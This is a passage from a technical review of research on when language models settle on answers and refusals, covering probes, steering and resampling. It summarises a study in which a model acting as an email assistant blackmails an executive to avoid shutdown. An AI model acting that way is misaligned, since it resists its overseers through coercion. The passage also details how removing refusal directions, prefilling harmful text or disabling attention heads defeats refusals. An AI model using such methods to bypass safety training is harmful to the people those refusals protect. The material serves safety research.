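2. At the end of each step, decode the activations into a probability for the correct answer's token, and count the answer as internally present if this exceeds 0.3.
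3. Check whether the correct answer has appeared in the text so far, and calculate the share of steps where the two checks agree.

For example, a trace might have six steps, with the internal reading passing 0.3 at step 2 and the text first stating the answer at step 5. The two checks agree at steps 1, 5 and 6, so the agreement is 50%, and the internal reading leads the text by three steps.

Average agreement was 61.9%, and it varied more between tasks than between models. On ProsQA, a planning task on graphs, it ranged from 4% to 37%. Both checks test for the correct answer rather than the answer the model eventually gives, so these percentages don't measure commitment directly. A trace in which neither check ever detects the correct answer scores 100% agreement, even if the model settled on a wrong answer early.

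The paper calls a mismatched step *confabulated* if the internal probability changes by less than 0.02 during it. Confabulated steps make up 58.0% of the mismatches, and the paper interprets them as text written after the model had settled on an answer. But the definition also covers steps where the text contains the answer while the internal probability stays low. A follow-up found that the answer never changed during confabulated steps in 314 traces. This is unsurprising, because the steps were selected for how little the probability moved.

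The paper decodes each layer with the *logit lens*, which passes the layer's activations through the matrix that normally converts the last layer's activations into logits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the answer's probability was 8 to 125 times higher at the last layer than at the first layer measured, depending on the task. In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the ratio reached 65,600 on MATH-500 but was below 1 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

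Some of this late rise is expected because the matrix is fitted to the last layer. The reading at that layer is the next token's probability, so it may detect only that the model is about to write the answer. Han and colleagues identified this problem. In one maths trace, the reading was 0.00 at the step containing the derivation and 1.00 at the step stating the result.

### Removing the answer's direction

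The same paper tested whether the internal reading matters by removing the answer token's direction at four depths in the model. If *d* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the edited activation is

*h* − α(*h*·*d*)*d*.

Setting α = 1 removes the component along *d*. The paper also used strengths of 3, 5 and 10, and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. At α = 5, a component of size *c* becomes −4*c*, so the edit pushes strongly against the answer instead of just removing the component.

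The table gives the share of answers that changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse, as a range over the four depths.

| Model | MATH-500 | ProsQA | GPQA-Diamond | Problems per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7–23% | 5–8% | 0–7% | 60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5–12% | 25–38% | 0–5% | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5–25% | 10–30% | 0% | 20 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10–40% | 10–55% | 5–10% | 20 |

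The effects depended heavily on the task. The highest rate came 86% of the way through the layers on ProsQA, but the same model's highest rate on MATH-500 came halfway through, so answers do not settle at a single depth. Model size had little clear effect. The table's figures average 8% and 10% for the smaller and larger Qwen2.5 models, and 14% and 19% for the distilled ones. The paper reports different averages (12.8%, 11.7%, 16.1% and 16.7%).

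The 55% is 11 of 20 problems, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 74%, and it is the largest of 48 such figures. Some of the changes were breakdowns in which the distilled 32B model repeated fragments of the answer token until the output ended. The model normally solves 98.3% of ProsQA problems, so nearly any breakdown on them counts as a changed answer. The paper reports no comparison with a random direction for this test. In the last layers, the edit directly lowers the answer token's logit, which can stop the model from writing a word without affecting how it chose the answer.

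One of two further controls on the text itself cuts the trace at the confabulated step with the highest answer probability and forces the model to answer there. Accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than with a cut one or two steps away, with a gain of 8.0 points on logical deduction and about zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than with a cut at a random step, but this comparison overstates the benefit because a random cut often comes before the model has worked out the answer.

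The other control keeps the whole trace but replaces the text of one confabulated step with text from another trace. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 2.0 when a nearby step was replaced and 2.1 when a random one was. The confabulated steps therefore contributed little to the answer, but so did most other single steps.

### Why hand-written edits can fail

A hand-written sentence inserted into a model's reasoning may have little effect because it doesn't fit that reasoning. *Thought Branches* tests this in a scenario where a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In some runs the model blackmails him. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider, from four sources: their own writing, another model's reasoning, the same model's reasoning in a different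 run, and new samples from the model continuing from the exact text before the insertion.

Sentences from the first three sources changed the blackmail rate little on average. Resampled sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model continued as if the sentence were not there in 24.5% of cases after a hand-written sentence, compared with 11.4% after a resampled one. It changed its plan at similar rates, 64.7% and 67.4% respectively.

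The difference in effect between resampled and handwritten sentences must come from their wording, because the same prefix gives the same probabilities for all continuations whether the model sampled it or an investigator typed it. A resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea just before it, while a stock "But I'm not sure" may refer to nothing in particular. Resampled sentences may also contain more than the intended doubt, such as the start of a new plan, because the researchers selected them by similarity of meaning.

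The advantage doesn't clearly carry over to maths problems, where the model ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences but only 9.2% of hand-written ones, perhaps because a correction to a calculation depends less on context.

### Checking whether removed content returns

Because a model can bring a removed idea back later, *Thought Branches* also measures how persistent each sentence's idea is. The method resamples from the sentence's position and finds the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the similarity is above a threshold, it resamples again from that new sentence, and so on until the idea no longer returns. The number of rounds the idea survives is its *resilience*.

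The paper then measures the sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears later. Suppose that 90% of continuations end in blackmail after a planning sentence. When the model rewrites that sentence, 90 of 100 continuations return to the plan, and 81 of those end in blackmail. The other 10 never mention the plan again, and 2 of those end in blackmail. Replacing the sentence lowers the blackmail rate from 90% to 83% across all 100 continuations, but the rate is 20% among those in which the plan never returns.

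The larger drop may overstate the sentence's effect. A model that decides against blackmail for some other reason has no need to write the plan, so selecting traces without the plan partly selects traces in which the model had already decided against blackmail. This makes the high importance of planning sentences harder to interpret, but it strengthens the finding about self-preservation. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their absence hardly changed the outcome, even on a measure that may overstate effects.

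The same researchers also transplanted text, much as others copy activations. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, then copied the first part of its reasoning to the same question without the hint. The longer the copied part, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. Across 40 questions the increase was usually gradual, so the hint's influence built up over many sentences instead of entering at one point.

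### A procedure for testing a commitment point

1. Resample without any intervention. If an output refused and the probability of refusal from that prefix is *q*, a plain rerun ends differently with probability 1 − *q*.
2. Confirm that the intervention can change the outcome at an earlier prefix where resampling shows that the outcome is still open.
3. Repeat it with several random vectors of the same length and with a vector for an unrelated decision. For text, use sentences that fit the context equally well but have different content.
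4. Start with a push the size of the natural difference between the two groups, and report the results at every strength.
5. Apply the intervention for the same number of tokens before and after the suspected commitment point.
6. Count unreadable, repetitive and unfinished outputs separately.

A steering vector can change the log-odds of compliance by the same amount before and after the point and still flip fewer outputs after it. Suppose that before the point, steering raises the probability of compliance from 20% to 70%, which adds 2.23 to the log-odds. If the probability of compliance is only 2% after the point, the same addition raises it to 16%. An investigator should therefore compare the changes in log-odds as well as the flip rates. If both fall sharply after the point, the model has become less responsive to the vector.

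An intervention's failure to change the outcome is evidence of commitment only if the same intervention worked at an earlier point in the output. Otherwise the steering vector may be too weak, in the wrong layer or unrelated to the outcome. One of these faults may explain why Zhang and colleagues steered the answer score without changing any answers. Han and colleagues drew no conclusion from their own steering experiment because it failed a preliminary check. Their probe passed a comparable test by recovering an artificial answer signal that they had added to the activations at a tenth of its full strength. Even a vector that worked earlier can fail later because the text already states the answer and the model copies it.

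If adding a vector easily flips the outcome, the investigator should first check whether random vectors also flip it and whether the outputs are still coherent. If the effect is specific to that vector, the vector can influence the outcome, but it may do so by changing how the model represents the request. An easy flip also doesn't show that the outcome was still undecided, because a strong enough intervention can change an outcome that every continuation would have reached without it.

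## Refusal in models that answer at once

Many chat models respond without first writing a reasoning trace. Whatever leads them to refuse must happen while they process the prompt or write the response, and in practice it happens early. Most refusals are recognisable from their first few words, and for many requests, nearly every response sampled from the prompt alone is a refusal.

### Why the choice comes so early

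A chat model receives the request inside a *chat template*, a fixed pattern of marker tokens that separates the user's turn from the model's. A few of these tokens follow the request. They are the same for every request, but their activations differ because attention brings in information from the request. The model computes the probabilities for the first token of the response from the activations at the last of these tokens. A refusal and a helpful answer usually start with different words, so those activations must already contain information about which is more likely.

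The template tokens also seem to contribute to the refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared refusal rates on harmful instructions with and without the closing template tokens. Llama-2-7B refused 100% of the instructions with the tokens and 85.3% without them, while Llama-3-8B refused 96.0% and 58.9%. A likely reason for the drop is that the models learned to refuse in prompts that contained these tokens. Most of the refusals remained without them, so the request alone is often enough to cause a refusal.

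Refusals also tend to begin with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Howard and colleagues found a similar pattern in a later model, Qwen2.5-7B, which began 87 of its 91 refusals on one set of harmful prompts with "I'm sorry, but I".

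Starting a response with a refusal phrase makes harmful content much less likely, even in a model with no safety training. Qi and colleagues tested base models, which have learned only to continue text. The Llama-2 7B base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions with no prescribed opening, 14.4% when its response started with "I apologize", and 2.1% when it started with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the figures were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%. People who write that they cannot do something seldom go on to do it, and the base models had learned this pattern, so part of the commitment to refusal after "I cannot" comes from ordinary text. However, the figures are for harmful responses, and some of the harmless ones may not have been refusals.

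### What safety training changed

To find out where training had altered the chat models, Qi and colleagues compared each one with its base model on harmful answers that another model had written to the same 330 instructions. At each position in an answer, they gave both models the instruction and the answer up to that point, then computed the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the chat model (*P*) and the base model (*Q*). Suppose that at the first position the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7 and "I" a probability of 0.3, while the chat model gives them 0.02 and 0.98. The divergence is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.3) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.7) = 1.09. If at the twentieth position the base model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the chat model gives them 0.62 and 0.38, the divergence is only about 0.001.

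In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment*. Training had taught the models to open with a refusal but had barely changed how they continued a harmful answer. When the models were given more of the harmful answer to continue, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

They trace this to how developers train chat models. People who write example responses seldom write one that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on responses the model writes itself. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal to such requests, it almost never starts to help, so training has few chances to teach it what to do after starting.

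The divergence is measured on answers that the chat model would hardly ever write, so it doesn't show when the model's own refusals become settled. It also reflects all the differences between a base model and a chat model, including conversational style, which probably affects the first tokens too.

Qi and colleagues proposed training models on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This increased the divergence at later positions and made the models more robust. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested how far the improvement reaches by having models continue from harmful text of different lengths. After 500 tokens of harmful text, the ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of requests, while a version with the extra training refused 47% to 61% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper describes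 as deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

Later training therefore seems to have let models switch to refusal further into a response, though still only up to a point. Further training on ordinary, harmless instructions largely undid the improvement in the specially trained Gemma, cutting its refusal rate after 100 tokens from 90% to 10%. These rates may be somewhat too low because they come from phrase matching on the next 50 tokens, which misses indirect refusals. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be able to switch later in a response.

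### Measuring refusal without generating a response

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, use two measurements that need only the prompt. One adds up the probabilities of the tokens that usually open the model's refusals, such as "I" for Llama and Gemma, or "I" and "As" for an early Qwen model. If the total is *P*, then

refusal score = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

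A total probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, 0.9 gives 2.2 and 0.999 gives 6.9. The logarithm spreads out probabilities close to 1. In Gemma 2B, the score separated harmful from harmless instructions well using only the probability of "I".

Like the first-token label discussed earlier, the score can be misleading if those tokens also begin helpful answers. The invented model from the opening section scores 2.2 on "I" alone, but its actual refusal rate of 54% corresponds to a score of 0.16. Extending the opening by one token to "I can't" corrects the score, because the probability of that opening is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. This requires one extra step of computation.

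The other measurement uses activations. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and averaged the activations at one layer and one of the closing template tokens. The *refusal direction* is the difference of the two means,

*r* = *μ* − *ν*,

where *μ* is the mean for harmful instructions and *ν* the mean for harmless ones. To measure a new prompt with activation *x*, an investigator projects it onto this direction. A convenient scale is

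*s* = (*x* − *ν*)·*r* / (*r*·*r*),

which is 0 for the average harmless instruction and 1 for the average harmful one. With two-number activations, let *μ* be (4, 1) and *ν* be (1, −3), so that *r* is (3, 4). A prompt with activation (3, 0) then gives *s* = (2 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.72, which is nearer to the harmful average.

Arditi and colleagues took the direction from the last token before the response in nine of the 13 open chat models they studied, and from a slightly earlier template token in the other four. They found that in all 13 models this direction both predicts and influences whether the model refuses.

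The projection, like any probe that compares different prompts, can pick up unrelated differences between them. The two groups differ in how harmful they are as well as in how often the model refuses them, so a high value may mean only that the request sounds dangerous. The scale also applies only to the layer and token position where the investigator computed the means. Activations in the middle of a response differ from those in the template for many other reasons, so following the projection through a response requires computing new means at those positions.

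### Different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests that aren't dangerous, such as incomplete questions or tasks they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, ambiguous questions, unsupported tasks, and questions that treat the model as a person. They used versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

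The directions were clearly different. Their cosine similarity in Gemma was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals over missing information or abilities.

A cosine similarity of 0.5 is only weak evidence of a shared refusal signal. Most of the categories used the same pool of harmless prompts, so their directions start from the same average. If the averages for two categories are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three points form an equilateral triangle, and the angle between the directions is 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5. Two categories could therefore produce this value even if they had nothing in common except being different from the harmless prompts.

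Steering provides better evidence that the directions share something. Joad and colleagues strengthened each direction in turn on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered models refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, every direction raised refusal to at least 92% on both groups. They compare this to a single control knob that increases justified and unjustified refusals together. But at these strengths the model refuses nearly everything, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which had essentially no effect, leaving refusal at 50% on harmful prompts and 47% on harmless ones.

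The directions did change the style of refusal. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that the model is not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality. Joad and colleagues also analysed the activations with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They found a small core of features common to all the categories and a longer list of features specific to one or a few categories.

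A refusal direction based on dangerous requests may measure refusal poorly when the model declines a question as unclear, so an investigator should build the direction from the kind of refusal under study. Joad and colleagues call the activations just before the response the model's "commitment-to-respond state", but they did not test whether the outcome was settled at that point.

### How temperature changes refusal

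A refusal that looks certain under greedy decoding can be less certain under sampling. Suppose a model has only two possible openings, a refusal with probability 0.999 and a helpful one with probability 0.001. Sampling at a temperature of 2 reduces the odds of refusal from 999:1 to their square root, about 32:1, so the probability of the helpful opening rises from 0.1% to about 3%.

Howard and colleagues measured the effect on seven models with 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten responses. At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9% of the sampled responses were still coherent refusals. The table gives the share of these prompts that received at least one coherent non-refusal in the ten responses. The last column gives the share when their method for preserving refusals is used.

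| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2 with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

At temperature 1, around 5% of Qwen2.5-7B's sampled responses were not refusals. If every prompt had the same 5% chance of a non-refusal, about 40% of prompts would produce at least one in ten samples, but only 17% did. The non-refusals must therefore be concentrated in a minority of prompts. For most of the other prompts, the output was probably committed to refusal before the first token, although ten refusals in ten samples cannot establish this for any single prompt.

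Raising the temperature changed the wording of refusals much more than it changed whether the model refused. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, the share of sampled responses that began with a stock refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at temperature 1 to 47.3% at temperature 2. The share that did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Most of the shift was to less standard refusals, such as advising the user against the idea. Labelling refusals by their opening phrase would therefore greatly overestimate how much refusal had weakened.

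### Refusal-gated decoding

Their method, *refusal-gated decoding*, checks how the greedy response starts before it lets the model sample:

1. Generate greedily from the prompt and compare the text with a list of known refusal openings after each token.
2. Continue as long as the text could still grow into a listed opening or already starts with one. "I" passes, and so does "I cannot help", but "I think" fails.
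3. If the text fails, discard it and sample a new response from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
4. If it never fails, return the finished greedy response.

The list combines common phrases with 2 to 20 openings learned for each model. A learned opening must indicate a refusal at least 98% of the time. Step 3 discards the test text, so a request that fails the check gets the same distribution of responses as it would without the gate.

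The gate raised the average share of preserved refusals at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%, about the same as generating and checking the full greedy response. At least 98.1% of the prompts that a model answered under greedy decoding still went to ordinary sampling. The check usually ended after one to three tokens, so the typical delay for these prompts was 2% to 4%. A variant reduced the delay to 0.5% or less by first reading the activations at the last prompt token and skipping the check if they clearly indicate compliance.

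The gate missed a fifth of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals because their openings weren't on the list. About four fifths of the responses then sampled for these requests were also refusals, so most of the requests led to refusal with or without a stock opening. Only 31 of the 8,512 greedy refusals from all seven models began by offering help and declined later, typically 22 tokens into the response.

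The gate returns the greedy response, which is fixed from the start, so its success doesn't show that the first tokens determine the outcome.

### When the word "sorry" appears in the layers

Howard and colleagues also studied how a refusal develops through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B. They used 17 refusals generated with greedy decoding, all beginning "I'm sorry, but I", and applied the logit lens at the positions just before particular words. At each layer, they recorded whether the word the model went on to write was already the top prediction.

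"Sorry" first became the leading prediction at block 22, in 14 of the 17 cases, and it led in all 17 by block 23. The word that starts the actual refusal, such as "cannot" or the "can" of "can't", led in none of the cases at block 18 and in 10 at block 22.

Howard and colleagues warn against treating block 22 as the place where the model decides to refuse. The readings show when certain words become the leading prediction in responses already known to be refusals, but they do not identify a causal decision point. The model can also represent a coming refusal before it favours a particular word for it. In all seven models, a linear probe at the last prompt token, before the response began, predicted with an AUROC of at least 0.992 whether the greedy response would be a refusal.

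Another of their measurements shows that an internal signal can closely follow the wording of a refusal. They selected a feature near the end of the network that was active much more often during refusal openings. In samples at temperature 2, it was active at 56% of the first four positions when the sample repeated the greedy opening, but at only 26% when the sample opened with a different known refusal phrase. A drop in such a feature may therefore mean only that the model is refusing in other words.

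### Reopening a response that has started

A model that has begun to help with a harmful request can still refuse partway through. The method in *Any-Depth Alignment* inserts the *assistant header*, the template tokens that normally open the model's turn, into the middle of a response. In one version, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted header, and the system ends the response if they contain a refusal. Otherwise, the system discards those tokens and the original response continues. In the other version, a linear probe reads the activations at the header and stops the response if they indicate harm.

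Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained the probe on harmful and harmless conversations, taking a reading every 25 tokens. Across the model families they tested, it classified over 99.5% of new readings correctly. Probes that read the last token the model had written did consistently worse. The table shows how often each method stopped or refused after 500 tokens of harmful text, for Gemma-2-9B on four sets of harmful requests.

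| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary continuation | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained to refuse in mid-response | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Header, then new text | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Header, then probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The last row counts the probe's alarms, which don't show that the model itself would have refused. The row above is better evidence of refusal because the model wrote those refusals. With the header, Claude Sonnet 4 also refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

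Gemma's ordinary continuations after those 500 tokens almost never turned into a refusal, so by that measure the model was committed to compliance. The header results don't contradict this, because the header, like a forced answer, adds text that the model would not have written there. The header also changes the task by starting a new turn, in which the model can respond to the harmful text instead of continuing it. The results may therefore show a new decision more than a reversal of the old one.

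Calling the first tokens of a response a commitment is reasonable if the claim is about ordinary continuations and rests on a measured rate. The commitment point still varies with the request. If the model refuses a request in nearly every sample, the point comes before the first token, and the opening words only reveal the outcome. If the model sometimes answers the request, one of the first tokens may well decide the outcome, and resampling after each of the first ten or so should show which one. The experiments on harmful text don't locate this point, because another model wrote that text and the tested models might never have produced it themselves.

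### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The signal at the inserted header reflects whether the conversation is harmful, which is not the same as whether the model will refuse. The difference is clearest in a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. After an inserted header, it often didn't refuse and was less reliable than better-aligned models, even though the probe detected harm nearly every time.

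*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds the same distinction within the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last template token, they clustered by whether the model refused. Steering along a harmfulness direction could also cause refusals, which makes harmfulness and refusal hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. But in a task designed to separate them, steering along the harmfulness direction had the opposite effect on the reply from steering along the refusal direction.

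The near-perfect probe that Howard and colleagues trained at the last prompt token may detect harm rather than refusal. Half of its training prompts were harmful and half harmless, and the models mostly refused the harmful ones, so a probe that detected only harm would also score well. A separate readout of the same activations distinguished ten categories of harm with an average AUROC of 0.937, and even at the earliest block it reached 0.903.

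An investigator can separate a model's detection of harm from its decision to refuse by sorting prompts into four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, harmless and refused, and harmless and answered. Suppose the groups contain 90, 10, 10 and 90 prompts. A detector that responds only to harm correctly predicts the model's decision on 180 of the 200 prompts. But it predicts refusal for all 100 harmful prompts, so it can't distinguish the 10 that the model answered from the 90 it refused.

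## Refusal in models that reason first or fill in text out of order

A model that writes a reasoning trace could settle on refusal while it processes the prompt, while it writes the trace, or when it starts the response. Repeated sampling can distinguish these cases. If the outcome is settled before the trace, nearly every trace leads to the same outcome. If it is settled during the trace, different traces can lead to different outcomes, but responses sampled from the same finished trace have the same outcome. If it stays open until the response, outcomes differ even among responses sampled from the same finished trace.

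### Comparing outcomes across traces

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, revised 2026) made this comparison on four open models. Three of them (R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B) learned to reason by imitating a larger model's outputs (distillation). The fourth, gpt-oss-20b, was trained with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught to reason about safety rules in its trace.

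The main dataset has 1,946 prompts from five collections of harmful and borderline requests. For this comparison, Yamaguchi and colleagues added 500 borderline prompts because gpt-oss-20b refused most of the main set. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and five responses per trace. A grader scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance) using the StrongREJECT formula.

They then compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a prompt with the standard deviation among responses that follow the same trace. Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every response after the first scores 0 and every response after the second scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the responses and 0 among those that follow the same trace, so the trace accounts for all the variation. If half the responses after each trace scored 1, both standard deviations would be 0.5, and the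 outcome would still be undecided when the trace ended.

| Model | Mean score | Average spread given the prompt | Average spread given the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The outcome is almost fixed once gpt-oss-20b has finished its reasoning trace, but in the two R1 models about half of the spread in scores remains at that point. Some of their outcomes may stay undecided until the response begins, although the score also varies with how specific and convincing a compliant response is.

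Part of the fall in the table comes from the calculation, because the first spread uses 25 scores and the second only five. If the trace had no influence and every response had a 5% chance of complying, a group of five would usually contain no compliance and so have no spread. The average standard deviation would be about 0.18 in groups of 25 and 0.09 in groups of five. When responses are scored only as refusal or compliance, this effect can reduce the average by at most about 60%, so it doesn't explain the 93% fall in gpt-oss-20b. It could explain a good part of the fall in the other three models.

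Individual prompts give clearer evidence. On one request, the distilled Llama model's five traces had average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and all ten responses for each trace received the same score. That pattern would be extremely unlikely if the trace had no influence.

A low spread given the prompt does not prove an early decision, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out. A model might check a request against its rules in every trace and refuse each time, just as its answer to a multiplication can be predictable before it has worked it out. A low spread given the finished trace is also limited evidence, because the trace may end by stating the decision. In one example, gpt-oss-20b's trace ends with the conclusion that it must refuse.

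### Which sentence decides

To locate the choice within the trace, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten continuations from the end of each sentence. For each of two models, they used 32 prompts drawn at random from those with a spread of at least 0.43 given the prompt and at most 0.03 given the trace. Because these thresholds select requests on which the trace decides the outcome, the results show where the decision falls in such cases but not how common such cases are.

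In the distilled Llama model, the spread dropped sharply near the start of the trace, often after the first sentence, while in gpt-oss-20b it fell gradually. The individual gpt-oss-20b traces that the paper displays also change gradually, which matters because an average over many traces can look gradual even if each one has a sudden jump. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the contrast can't be attributed to distillation alone.

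Yamaguchi and colleagues then gave the distilled Llama model different opening sentences from its own traces and sampled 15 continuations from each. They describe many of the openings as very similar in meaning, yet some almost always led to refusal and others to compliance. The paper lists 28 openings for six requests. Nine describe someone else as making the request, and all nine have an average score of 0.07 or less. Fourteen treat the request as the model's own problem without mentioning who asked, and their averages range from 0.18 to 0.99. The remaining five mix the two framings or only mention having to respond, and none averages above 0.39.

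The openings differ slightly in meaning, since the first kind mentions that a person wants the information. All the openings for a request follow the same prompt, so the outcome on these requests was not settled before the trace began, and it depended heavily on the words sampled in the first sentence.

The same openings had similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which also learned from DeepSeek-R1. The nine openings that describe someone else as asking averaged 0.15 or less in that model, and each opening's average differed by at most 0.40 between the two models. Both models may have inherited the association from DeepSeek-R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself or try openings from the Qwen model on the Llama model.

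They also removed refusal directions from the activations, one built from the closing tokens of the prompt and another from the tokens of the trace. On 24 requests that all four models normally refuse, removing the trace direction raised the distilled Llama model's average score to 0.89, while removing the prompt direction raised it to only 0.29. In the other three models, removing the prompt direction had a slightly larger effect. These results don't locate the decision, because the edit applied at every layer and every token. The edit also typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%, and with the prompt direction removed, gpt-oss-20b failed to finish 40% of its outputs.

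### Evidence for a choice before the trace

On a broader set of requests, the outcome looks much more settled at the start. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained linear probes on the activations at the first token of the trace in four models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B. The probes predicted whether the final response would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. These figures come from scoring harmful and harmless prompts separately, so a probe that detected only harm would not have done so well. A classifier given only the first token's text scored close to chance.

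Ri and colleagues also cut traces at several points and sampled eight responses from each cut. They measured disagreement as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of refusals. This equals 1 for an even split and 0.19 for a split of 95 to 5. After 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2 in every model. But the model responded straight after the cut, so agreement between responses doesn't rule out a change with further reasoning, as with forced answers.

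The visible reasoning seldom affected whether the model refused. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between sentences that leaned towards refusal and sentences that leaned towards compliance. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 responses before and after each switch, and 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect. About three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of responses already had the same outcome.

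These results are compatible with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who resampled only requests where the outcome wasn't clear from the prompt. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, and the outcome may be clear from the prompt for most of them. The probes used one response per prompt, so they can't show whether a second trace would have ended differently. Switching reasoning off changed the majority outcome on 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, so reasoning does affect the outcome for some prompts.

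Training can also affect when a model commits to refusing or complying. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model's activations before the reasoning trace to encode whether a safer model would refuse.

A signal before the reasoning trace may still reflect recognition of harm more than a decision to refuse. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found signs of a safety concern in a medical model while it read 11 of the 14 requests it later refused, and none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal mostly appeared only once the model was writing. When it complied with an unsafe request, the same signs of concern appeared, but signs of refusal did not.

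### A drop at the end of the trace

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, applied a refusal probe at every token of the prompt and the reasoning trace. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high through the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the trace. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. They also switched off 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the refusal score, which cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded to below 10%.

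The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so its high score during the reasoning may reflect harm in the request more than a coming refusal. The drop would then mean that the closing tokens carry less information about harm, or carry it in a form the probe can't detect.

The drop also doesn't show that the outcome changed at the closing tokens. Once the reasoning is complete, those tokens are nearly certain, so writing them can barely change the probability of refusal. The model may have been likely to comply for many sentences while the probe's score stayed high. Consistent with this, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that when a trace turns harmful, the final answer tends to be harmful too.

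An outcome can be settled as the model leaves the reasoning trace only if the first words of the response determine it. Sampling many responses after the same finished trace would test this directly. The remaining variation in the distilled models suggests that this happens on some requests.

### The first token of the trace

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, place the failure at the opposite end of the trace. They compared three distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. From each chat model they derived a refusal vector *v* for every layer, and measured the strength of the refusal signal at token *t* as the average over all *L* layers,

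*S*(*t*) = (1/*L*) × Σ over layers of *h*·*v*,

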